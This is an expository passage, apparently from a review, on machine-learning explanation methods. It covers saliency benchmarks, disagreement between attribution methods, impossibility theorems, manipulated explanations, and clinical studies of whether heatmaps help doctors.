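A popular test for photographs checks whether the heatmap falls on the object that the network identified. In the pointing game, a heatmap counts as a hit if its brightest pixel lies inside a box around the object. A stricter measure calculates the share of the total pixel score that falls within the object's exact outline.

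*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) used both measures to compare 13 methods on 8 image networks. It explained each network's predicted class for the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with the same settings throughout. ResNet-50 was the convolutional network, and the other seven were transformers or mixtures of the two designs. Attention rollout and AttnLRP ran only on the standard transformer, ViT-B/16, because they don't cover the kinds of attention in the others.

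The table shows the results for Grad-CAM and VarGrad. Like SmoothGrad, VarGrad computes gradients for many noisy copies of the image, but it scores each pixel by how much its gradient varies across those copies.

| Network | Grad-CAM, pointing | VarGrad, pointing | Grad-CAM, share on object | VarGrad, share on object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
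| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Chance | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Grad-CAM's pointing score falls from 0.98 on ResNet-50 to 0.55 on EfficientViT-B2, which is below chance. The EfficientViT networks use linear attention, which omits the softmax and needs less compute. Nishankar and colleagues found that the last feature maps in one of these networks were much flatter than in Swin-B. They suggest that every position in those maps already mixes information from the whole image, so the brightest cell no longer shows where the object is.

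Other methods also ranked differently from one network to another. Across pairs of networks, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.35, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, the correlation was only 0.17. Good results on a convolutional network are therefore weak evidence that a method will locate objects well on a network with a different design.

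The pointing game is also too easy. The boxes cover 59% of the image on average, so a map that peaks near the centre will usually score a hit. On ResNet-50, eight of the eleven methods scored at least 0.92. When Nishankar and colleagues scored six gradient and class activation methods against the exact outlines instead, none placed more than 0.60 of its total attribution on the object. Grad-CAM had three perfect pointing scores, but the matching shares on the object were 0.51, 0.60 and 0.55.

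These shares are still well above chance. If an object covers 18% of an image and receives 60% of the total score, its pixels score on average nearly seven times as much as the background pixels. Grad-CAM's maps are also too coarse to follow an outline closely.

#### Stability, faithfulness and speed

Nishankar and colleagues also measured how much each map changed when they altered the image slightly. Grad-CAM++ was very stable on ResNet-50 (0.19, where lower is better) but not on ViT-B/16 (17.18). Its formula divides by a quantity that can approach zero when all the tokens attend to one another. A few images accounted for most of the instability. In a repeat with 100 images, the median was 2.0 and the worst image scored 523.

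Stability alone is not evidence that an explanation is faithful, since a map that never changed would be perfectly stable. Attention rollout had the best stability score, 0.09, but a pointing score of 0.64, barely above chance.

The direct tests of faithfulness were inconclusive. One test repeatedly altered 224 values, less than half a percent of the image, and checked whether their total attribution correlated with the change in output. The correlations averaged between −0.07 and 0.09, and the differences between methods were not statistically significant (p = 0.57). Each image had only 20 trials, and the scores for single images had a standard deviation of about 0.23, which is what 20 pairs of unrelated numbers would produce.

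On a second faithfulness measure, Grad-CAM scored 0.229 with ResNet-50 but −0.093 with MaxViT-S. The differences between methods on this measure were no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. The benchmark therefore gives clear results about where the maps fall and how stable they are, but not about which method is most faithful.

Computing time ranged from about 21 milliseconds per image for SmoothGrad to 11 seconds for occlusion. Small differences in computing time mean little, because SmoothGrad was measured as faster than a single gradient even though it has to compute several gradients.

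#### Limits of the comparison

Nishankar and colleagues ran the randomized methods with only one seed, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. With eight networks, the statistical tests could confirm only large differences, such as SmoothGrad's advantage over the plain gradient and gradient times input on pointing.

The networks also range from roughly 9 million to 88 million weights, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a network's design from that of its size, as Nishankar and colleagues acknowledge. Software matters too. On ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM's instability was 1.94 in the main run but 0.27 in the repeat, which used a different implementation and read from a different layer.

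Kowsar and colleagues provide some independent support for the main finding. They tested three networks on ImageNet and ten collections of medical images, and the rankings again changed with the network and the type of image. For example, Grad-CAM had the best insertion score for ResNet-50 on ImageNet but the worst insertion and deletion scores for a ResNet-50 trained on images of blood cells.

The most basic limit of every overlap test is that the network may rely on the background, as with the huskies in the snow. A faithful map would then highlight the background, but the test would score it lower than a map that wrongly highlighted the dog. Pasting the object onto a different background can show which of the two the network relies on, though the edited photograph may be unfamiliar to the network too.

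## Why do methods disagree, and what has been proved about their limits?

Explanation methods disagree mainly because they measure different things about the same prediction, and one measurement can be a poor guide to another. In particular, researchers have proved that scores dividing up an output don't, in general, show how the output would respond to a small change in the input.

### Three answers for one small network

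The network f(x1, x2) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) outputs 1 at (2, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0). Earlier sections derived three different pairs of scores for this output.

| Scores for x1 and x2 | Method | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | Gradient | How fast does the output change when one input changes slightly? |
| 0 and 0 | Occlusion | How far does the output fall when one input goes and the other stays? |
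| 2/3 and 1/3 | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT | How much does each input add when both grow together from the baseline? |
| 1/2 and 1/2 | Shapley values, LIME with equal weights | How much does each input add on average when the other may be present or absent? |

As those derivations showed, each pair of scores is a correct answer to a different question. The scores mislead only when someone uses them to answer another question. For example, a person who wants to lower the output might read 2/3 as a reason to reduce x1 a little, which would not lower it.

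### How much do methods disagree in practice?

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, asked 25 data scientists what they count as a disagreement between explanations. Most said that explanations disagree when they have different top features (21 people), opposite signs for the same feature (19) or a different order among the top features (18). Nearly all (24) said that scores aren't comparable across methods.

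The researchers turned these answers into measures. Suppose one method ranks age first, prior offences second and sex third, while another ranks prior offences first, age second and sex third. Their feature agreement is 1 because the top three features are the same. Their rank agreement is 1/3 because only sex has the same position in both lists.

One study compared the gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP. On a network trained on COMPAS data with seven features, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients. But each method in the first pair disagreed strongly with both methods in the second. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods' rankings of the features were negatively correlated for some defendants.

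Disagreement was stronger on a credit dataset with 20 features, and stronger still on news texts, where every word is a feature. For the top 11 words, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1. Sampling noise probably explains little of this disagreement, because the researchers used enough samples for the explanations to stabilize.

LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions of photographs, produced rankings with a correlation of 0.90. The correlation was 0.001 between the rankings from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels. Scoring larger units may make agreement easier, but this comparison can't show that, because LIME and KernelSHAP are also more similar to each other than Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad are.

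Sarpong and Commey credit this study with a median rank correlation below 0.5, but the paper gives no such figure.

#### How practitioners choose

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for predictions of the COMPAS network. In 68% of the responses, participants said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. According to the paper's appendix, the pairs shown were those where the two methods' rankings correlated best, so typical pairs may disagree more.

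When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 67% of the time and gradient times input only 7%. They often preferred a method for its theory or because it was newer (33%), because its explanation matched their intuition (32%), or because they considered LIME and SHAP better for tabular data (23%). Relying on intuition is risky because it can hide the faults that an explanation should expose.

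Of the 19 participants who described their own work, 14 had seen methods disagree in it. Seven of the 14 used personal rules, such as picking a favourite method; five had no way to decide; and two used a measure such as faithfulness. The paper's headline figure, that 86% used arbitrary rules or didn't know what to do, therefore represents 12 of these 14 people.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the network so that explanation methods agree more. This could spare users a difficult choice between methods, but agreement isn't evidence of faithfulness. In the small network, the gradient and occlusion both give the two inputs scores of zero, even though removing both inputs together changes the output.

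### Methods as different approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) show in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that eight methods all fit a linear model to the network over some neighbourhood of the input. They trace much of the disagreement between methods to differences in the neighbourhood and in what the linear model has to match.

| Method | Neighbourhood | What the linear model matches |
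|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Points extremely close to the input | Gradients |
| SmoothGrad | The input plus random noise | Gradients |
| C-LIME, a version of LIME with continuous noise | The input plus random noise | Outputs |
| Integrated Gradients | The input scaled by a random number from 0 to 1 | Gradients |
| Gradient times input | The input scaled by a number just below 1 | Gradients |
| LIME | Masked copies, weighted by closeness to the input | Outputs |
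| KernelSHAP | Masked copies, with Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | Copies with one feature masked | Outputs |

The mean of a set of numbers has the smallest average squared distance to them, so the linear model that best matches the gradients in a neighbourhood has the average gradient as its weights. For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the linear model uses the scaling factors instead of the features, which multiplies the weights by the input.

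The scheme predicts the pattern that Krishna and colleagues found. On a network that predicted life expectancy from 20 features, the gradient and SmoothGrad again gave similar explanations, while LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input formed a second group. The scheme doesn't cover DeepLIFT, Grad-CAM or guided backpropagation.

#### No explanation fits every neighbourhood

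Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. However well a linear explanation fits one neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least the smallest worst-case error any linear model could achieve over all inputs.

In the small network, consider the inputs on the line from (0, 0) to (2, 1), where the sum s runs from 0 to 3. The output equals s until s reaches 1, then stays at 1. The linear model with the smallest maximum error on this line is (s + 1)/3, which is off by 1/3 when s is 0, 1 or 3. The gradient's model, which always predicts 1, is exact near (2, 1) but off by 1 at the baseline, (0, 0).

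The theorem is not very surprising, because proving it only requires picking a neighbourhood that contains a badly fitted point. In practice, it means that "the best explanation" is undefined until someone specifies which changes to the input matter.

#### Which method should one choose?

Han and colleagues recommend methods that would recover the network exactly if it were linear. For continuous features, this favours the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME, which return the weights, whereas the methods in the second group return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. For features that are on or off, they recommend LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion.

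That advice suits questions about sensitivity better than questions about shares, such as where the final capital came from in the earlier investment example.

They have a stronger objection to using on/off masks with continuous features. The function sin(πx) is 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1, but rises to 1 in between. Masking a feature by changing it from 1 to 0 therefore shows no effect.

The ranking of methods also depends on the test used to evaluate them. When Han and colleagues set the lowest-ranked features to zero, the second group did best at identifying unimportant features, but when they added noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best.

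### Can shares of the output reveal how a model behaves?

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if a feature changed, for example whether a higher income would help a loan applicant or whether a watermark affects a diagnosis. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that Integrated Gradients and SHAP can't guarantee better answers to such questions than random guessing, unless we know more about the model.

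The paper that proves the theorem cites a study of cancer trials by Ruishan Liu and colleagues, which took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the measured benefit of treatment. The theorem shows that this inference isn't reliable in general.

#### The statement and its assumptions

Suppose a user wants to know how the output behaves when one feature moves within a distance δ of its current value. The user must choose between two possibilities, such as the output rising or falling as the feature increases. They see only the attributions for this input, but can apply any decision rule to them, including a randomized one.

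Let p0 be the rule's lowest probability of being right among all models with the first behaviour, and p1 the lowest among all models with the second. The theorem says that

p0 + p1 ≤ 1

Tossing a coin already achieves 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 without looking at the model. The result rests on four assumptions.

- The method is complete, so its scores add up to the output minus the (average) baseline output.
- The method is linear in a particular sense. If the model is a sum of separate functions of one feature each, every feature gets the score that its own function would get alone.
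- The baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood. A black image is usually far enough from a photograph.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to contain models that behave in either way near the input and consist of linear pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy this.

#### Why the theorem holds

Integrated Gradients gives x1 a score of 2/3 in the small network, although changing x1 slightly at (2, 1) does nothing. It's also possible to build networks with the same scores that do respond to x1, in either direction. Take the function

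h(x1) = 1 − |x1 − 1|

The function h is 0 at x1 = 0, rises to 1 at x1 = 1 and returns to 0 at x1 = 2. Since h has the same value at the baseline and the input, a complete and linear method gives it a score of zero. Adding or subtracting h therefore leaves all the attributions unchanged.

| Network | Integrated Gradients | Shapley values | Output when x1 goes from 2 to 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | 2/3 and 1/3 | 1/2 and 1/2 | Stays at 1 |
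| f + h | 2/3 and 1/3 | 1/2 and 1/2 | Falls to 0.9 |
| f − h | 2/3 and 1/3 | 1/2 and 1/2 | Rises to 1.1 |

All three are ReLU networks, since ReLUs can compute absolute values. Any rule that uses only the scores must have the same probability p of answering "falls" for f + h and f − h. It is therefore right with probability p for f + h and 1 − p for f − h, and these add up to 1, as in the theorem.

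For any two behaviours near an input, the general proof constructs a pair of models that have those behaviours but receive the same score. It fixes each model near the input, then changes it farther away until the score reaches a chosen value. This works because completeness ties the score to the output at the baseline, which can be far from the region the user cares about.

#### Experiments on eight datasets

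The theorem concerns the worst case, and training might produce networks that are easier to interpret, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. Five datasets were tabular (wines, credit applications, chess positions, proteins and abalone), and three contained images (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10).

For 20 test cases per network, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the output. They then checked whether the attributions predicted two things: whether raising the feature gave a higher output than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

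SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the tests. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to random guessing.

The image results are harder to interpret than those from tabular data, and therefore less convincing. They concern single pixels, while people usually read a heatmap by region, and the software computed SHAP by masking groups of pixels. The gradient's failure is also surprising, since the gradient measures nearly the same thing as the first test.

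#### Asking the model directly

A user with a precise question can often answer it by running the model. For example, running the small network at x1 = 1.9 and x1 = 2.1 shows whether small changes in x1 affect the output.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that querying a model at random points can detect a change in its output with a guaranteed probability if the output can't change too abruptly. Suppose the output changes by at most 1 per unit of a feature, and the user asks whether raising the feature by up to 0.05 can move the output by 0.01. If it can, the output must differ from its current value on at least a fifth of that range. Each random point in the range has at most an 80% chance of missing this part, so 11 points have a more than 90% chance of hitting it at least once.

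The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs for ten pixels under a watermark. That is feasible for many models, but the approach wouldn't work for every pixel of a photograph at once.

#### What the theorem leaves open

This theorem is about what follows when a method satisfies completeness and linearity, as Integrated Gradients and SHAP do under mild conditions. Later papers misstate it. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, describe it as a proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist. Sarpong and Commey say that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

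The scores also correctly measure what they are defined to measure. In all three networks in the table, x1 contributes a 2/3 share along the straight line from the baseline. The theorem doesn't apply to the gradient, SmoothGrad or LIME, which aren't complete. The gradient reliably detects sensitivity to changes that are small enough for the model, but it can fail for larger ones. The proof covers SHAP with independent replacement, and Bilodeau and colleagues leave conditional replacement to future work.

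Extra knowledge about the model can also make explanations informative. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) examines how much an explanation narrows down the functions a model could be computing, once the user has seen the prediction. Common methods add nothing without assumptions about the model, but they become informative if the user knows that the model is simple or robust.

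For example, if the gradient is zero at one point but can jump, we can infer little about the output at a point 0.1 away. If the gradient can change by at most 1 per unit of distance, the output can change by at most 0.005 between the two points. Few users of large networks have a guaranteed limit on how fast the gradient changes.

### Equally good models can rank features differently

Bilodeau's theorem compares models that behave differently but get the same scores, and these models needn't be equally accurate. Caraker and colleagues study the reverse situation, in which equally good models get different scores. They prove that when features are correlated, no ranking of the features can have all three of these properties:

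- faithful: it puts one feature above another whenever the model gives the first a higher score
- stable: it is the same for every equally good model
- complete: it orders every pair of features, with no ties

"Complete" here has nothing to do with scores adding up to the output.

The rent models from an earlier section predict the same rent for every flat in the data, but one gives area 200 and rooms 0, while another gives area 80 and rooms 120. A single ranking has to put either area or rooms first, so it must be unfaithful to one of the models.

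The proof is short and assumes that for any two correlated features, some equally good models rank them in opposite orders. Caraker and colleagues formalised the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. This guarantees that the conclusion follows from the assumption, but experiments are needed to find out how often real models satisfy the assumption.

#### How often rankings flip

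In one experiment, researchers trained 50 boosted tree models on breast cancer data with different random seeds. Two measurements of tumour size had a correlation of 0.98, and their order of importance differed in 48% of comparisons between models. Correlation alone wasn't enough to make the order unstable. Another pair of features, with a correlation of 0.82, changed order in only 2% of comparisons because one was clearly more important.

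Neural networks were less stable than boosted trees. Of 435 pairs of features, 87% changed order in more than 10% of comparisons, compared with 37% for the trees. Repeated KernelSHAP runs on a single network reordered only 11% of pairs that often, so most of the instability came from differences between the networks. The 37% for trees overstates the effect of retraining because each model also had its own test set. With a fixed test set, it fell to 23%.

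These rankings average over many cases, but explanations of single cases can also change. In a simulation with 25 boosted tree models and correlated income features, the main reason given to 43% of 6,602 rejected loan applicants depended on which model produced the explanation.

Caraker and colleagues propose averaging the attributions of many models and accepting ties between features that the data can't separate. They say that averaging 25 models brings the flip rate below 1%, but it was still 30% for the two tumour measurements. It fell to zero with 50 models, probably because they had trained only 50, so only one average was possible.

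Averaging scores across models is useful for learning which features matter in the data, but it is less suitable for explaining a decision by one deployed model, which has its own fixed scores. A rejected applicant needs to know which features that model's decision depended on, even if another model's decision would have depended on different ones.

### Fragile and manipulated explanations

In 2019, Amirata Ghorbani, Abubakar Abid and James Zou showed that changes to an input too small for people to notice can greatly alter the same network's attributions without changing its prediction.

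The small network shows how this can happen. At (0.6, 0.39), the inputs add up to 0.99, the output is 0.99 and the gradient is (1, 1). At (0.6, 0.41), the output is 1 and the gradient is (0, 0), because the hidden unit has switched off. Both gradients are correct, so the fragility comes from the network, not from an error in the method. In a deep network, an attacker can search for a change that produces a particular heatmap.

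Integrated Gradients barely changes in this example, going from (0.60, 0.39) to about (0.59, 0.41), because it averages the gradient over the whole line from the baseline to the input. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, also helps. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the two explanations become about (0.53, 0.53) and (0.47, 0.47). Another defence replaces each ReLU with a smooth curve when computing the explanation. Both defences explain a smoothed version of the network, and neither guarantees stable explanations for a deep network.

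Complete stability isn't always desirable. Hidde Fokkema and colleagues proved in 2022 that attributions varying continuously with the input can fail to show people how to change a decision. The best way to change the input can switch abruptly between similar inputs, and a useful explanation has to switch with it.

#### Models built to mislead

A developer can build a model that hides its use of a sensitive feature. Suppose a loan model has a column for race, a harmless column such as preferred contact method, and nine columns, such as age, that are never zero for a real applicant. The model returns the race column if all nine are nonzero and the harmless column otherwise, so every real decision depends only on race.

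For an applicant with a 1 in both the race and harmless columns, Shapley values with an all-zero baseline are 0.1 for race and 0.9 for the harmless column. Adding race changes the output only if all nine other columns are already present, which happens in a tenth of the orders.

Filling the gaps with other applicants' values defeats this simple trick, because the nine columns are then never zero. But a more elaborate model can learn to recognise unusual combinations of values. Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues used this in 2020 to make both LIME and SHAP produce misleading explanations.

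Conditional replacement is a defence if the values it fills in are realistic. An auditor can also change only the race column in real applications. In the example, this changes the output from 1 to 0, which shows that the model uses race. The test is less reliable if changing race creates an unusual record that the model can detect.

A developer may not need to alter the model to get a favourable explanation. When methods and baselines give different answers, the developer can report whichever looks best. Auditors can make this harder by fixing the question, method and baseline before anyone sees the results.

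## Do these explanations help the people who use them?

Local explanations have helped researchers find faults in trained models and form hypotheses that laboratory experiments later supported. The evidence that they help people decide when to trust a single prediction is much weaker. In several of the better studies, showing an explanation with the prediction helped little or no more than showing the prediction alone.

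### Finding faults in a model

A model can reach high accuracy by relying on a feature that merely correlates with the right answer in its data. Researchers call this a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language.

*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network, and the other was an older kind of model based on Fisher vectors, which are statistical summaries of small patterns in an image. Both did well on horses. Layer-wise relevance propagation attributed the network's horse classifications mostly to the horse and rider, but the older model's mostly to the lower left corner of the image. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a source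 tag there, a line of text naming where the picture came from.

The researchers checked this by editing the photographs. Cutting out the tag lowered the older model's score for "horse" but barely changed the network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older model's prediction from "car" to "horse".

The network had a fault of its own, which the researchers missed when they looked through its heatmaps for all 20 classes. They found it with spectral relevance analysis, which computes a heatmap for every image in a class and groups similar heatmaps for a person to inspect. In one group for "aeroplane", the relevance lay along the image borders. The network accepts only square images, so the software had padded the photographs' edges, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. Changing the type of padding strongly affected the network's output. A bright border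 is harder to dismiss as noise when it appears in many heatmaps than when it appears in one.

#### Chest X-rays and COVID-19

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way. Their 408 positive images came mainly from figures in scientific papers and from websites, and their 112,120 negative images came from a single US hospital. A network could use any systematic difference between the sources to predict the diagnosis.

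The networks lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. To find out why, the researchers computed heatmaps with Expected Gradients. Some heatmaps highlighted the lungs, but many highlighted the image corners, the shoulders, or the small letters that radiographers place on an X-ray to mark left and right.

They then swapped these letters between a positive and a negative image. The swap multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 for the negative image by about a million and divided the odds for the positive image by about 280. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only about four raised the negative image's score as much, and none lowered the positive image's score as much.

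The drop in accuracy had already shown that something was wrong, so the heatmaps helped by suggesting what it was. But testing at a new hospital won't always reveal such a problem. DeGrave and colleagues showed that networks can recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from either source. If one of these is related to the diagnosis at both the original and the new hospital, a network can rely on it and still do well at the new one.

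Some shortcuts are also hard to see in a heatmap because they have no location. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* looks for them by training a separate network to tell positive from negative images using only one property, such as sharpness. If this network does better than chance, the property predicts the label. In COVIDx, an early public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, both sharpness and contrast predicted the label. Three collections assembled by medical professionals had neither problem.

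#### False cues that nobody suspects

In these cases, experts were looking for faults and had time to follow up what they found. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations also work for people who don't know what to look for. They took X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to one class as a false cue, and trained networks on the images. They counted a network as faulty if adding the cue to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class, and as normal if it moved fewer than 10%.

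Heatmaps from the faulty networks usually highlighted the tag when it was in the image, but so did heatmaps from normal networks, which hardly used the tag. The researchers scored each heatmap by how closely it resembled one that marked only the tag, with 1 being a perfect match. For dog photographs, gradient maps scored 0.71 with the faulty network and 0.76 with the normal one. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

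The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to judge networks that classified dog breeds. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each network for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers randomly assigned them to conditions, half of which included a warning about possible false cues. One of the explanations was TCAV, which measures how strongly a class score depends on a concept the user chooses. The table shows the median ratings.

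| Explanation shown | Faulty network, no warning | Faulty network, warning | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who were warned and also saw TCAV explanations rejected the faulty network. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works when the cue is unknown. The median ratings are slightly more favourable to the methods, since every explanation lowered unwarned participants' rating of the faulty network from 4 to 3. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and participants who saw influential training images rated the faulty and normal networks the same, with or without a warning.

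*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations can reveal unknown cues. The two positions are compatible if the heatmaps contain the information but people don't notice it. A program that compares thousands of heatmaps from two networks can detect differences that a person looking at a few heatmaps from one network would miss, as the aeroplane example suggests.

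### Do explanations improve medical decisions?

Doctors often see heatmaps as an aid to reading scans, so a heatmap should at least mark the right place. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven methods with radiologists on ten findings, such as fluid around the lungs. Two radiologists outlined each finding to provide the reference, and three others outlined it again to show how well people agree. The researchers then converted the heatmaps to outlines and measured how much these overlapped with the reference.

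Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but its overlap with the reference outlines was on average 27% lower than the radiologists'. The brightest point of its map landed inside the outline 29% less often than the point the radiologists chose. The gap in overlap was largest for lung lesions, at 76%, and Grad-CAM did worst on findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, Grad-CAM's overlap was 56% higher than the radiologists'.

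The networks were excellent at detecting support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, with a score of 0.969 where 1 is perfect, but Grad-CAM's brightest point fell on the device in only 36% of the images. Saporta and colleagues say they can't tell whether such errors come from Grad-CAM or from networks that rely on other parts of the image. They also didn't test whether the heatmaps changed anyone's diagnosis.

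#### An experiment with biased models

In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published a randomised experiment in which 457 hospital clinicians judged whether patients with acute breathing problems had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that the survey covered hospitals in 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, each clinician saw nine cases: two without help, six with a model's predictions and one with advice from a hypothetical colleague. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps with the predictions.

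Some predictions came from a standard model and others from a deliberately biased one. Without help, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table shows how their accuracy changed, in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps reduced the harm from the biased model by about 2 points. Most of the harm remained, and the reduction was small enough to be due to chance. This was a favourable test for explanations, because the biased model's heatmaps gave clinicians the evidence they needed to reject its predictions. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of heatmaps that highlighted low bone density in patients over 80, which is irrelevant to the diagnosis.

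#### Persuasion can look like help

An explanation can make people's decisions more accurate without helping them recognise wrong predictions. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right, and a doctor accepts 70% of its answers, whether they are right or wrong. The doctor accepts 56 right answers and rejects 6 wrong ones, making 62 correct decisions. If a convincing heatmap raises acceptance to 80% for both right and wrong answers, the doctor accepts 64 right answers and rejects 4 wrong ones, making 68 correct decisions. Accuracy rises by 6 points, even though the doctor is now more likely to follow the model when it is wrong.

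A study therefore has to report results separately for correct and incorrect predictions. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the advice was correct, and acknowledges this as a limitation. When the advice is always correct, anything that makes people follow it more often will improve their accuracy.

*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a larger benefit. Three radiologists read 912 images without help, then read the same images with Grad-CAM maps. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% (from about 30 errors to about one), and they took about 25% less time. Some of the improvement may come from having seen the images before. A heatmap over a suspected tumour also reveals the model's prediction, so the study can't separate the benefit of the explanation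 from that of the prediction.

#### Reviews and meta-analyses

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Nearly half of them appeared in 2025. The table shows how many studies measured each outcome directly.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
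|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Decisions or accuracy | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Clinical usefulness | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety when the model is wrong | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Most of the results look positive except in the last row, which covers only six studies. In one of them, clinicians accepted 86% of the predictions that the researchers knew to be wrong. The two positive results in that row came from systems designed to make people reconsider, for example by presenting arguments for opposing diagnoses.

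The evidence in the other rows is also weaker than the counts suggest. The median study had 10 clinicians, and the reviewers rated 31 of the studies at high risk of bias. Some studies also count as positive because of the effect of the predictions rather than the explanations. For example, the review lists a study of 35 neurosurgeons as positive because their accuracy on brain scans rose from 82.5% to 88.5% when they saw a model's predictions and SmoothGrad maps. But the predictions alone raised it to 87.7%, and the further 0.8 points with the maps were not statistically significant.

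Several other studies that the reviewers rated at low risk of bias also give reasons for caution:

- In an emergency department, 45 physicians received predictions with Grad-CAM maps during real work. The model was accurate, but the physicians didn't change their diagnoses.
- In a breast cancer study with 28 clinicians, adding more detailed explanations made the system harder to understand, left trust unchanged and made diagnoses worse.
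- A study of 27 ophthalmologists compared how well they understood six kinds of output with how well they thought they did. The two often differed, which casts doubt on the many studies that rely on clinicians' own ratings.

In a comparison with 118 people, participants understood and trusted counterfactuals more than LIME or layer-wise relevance propagation. They weren't medical experts, so the result may not carry over to doctors. Ud Din and colleagues find that explanations based on examples or concepts are more often linked to better decisions than heatmaps are, but far fewer studies have tested them. In one study, example-based explanations raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%.

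Meta-analyses, which statistically combine many experiments, have had similar results. In 2022 Max Schemmer and colleagues found that people performed better with an AI's predictions and explanations than without help, but no better than with the predictions alone. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments on people working with AI in medicine and other fields. On average, a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, and the researchers found no significant sign that explanations changed this. These averages cover very different tasks, so they don't rule out a benefit in particular settings.

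### Are the best-scoring heatmaps the most useful?

Developers often choose a method by its scores on automatic tests, because experiments with people are slow and expensive. Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, checked whether these tests are a good substitute for such experiments. They randomly assigned 166 graduates in information or communication technology to see heatmaps from Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME. The heatmaps explained ResNet-50's classifications of ImageNet photographs.

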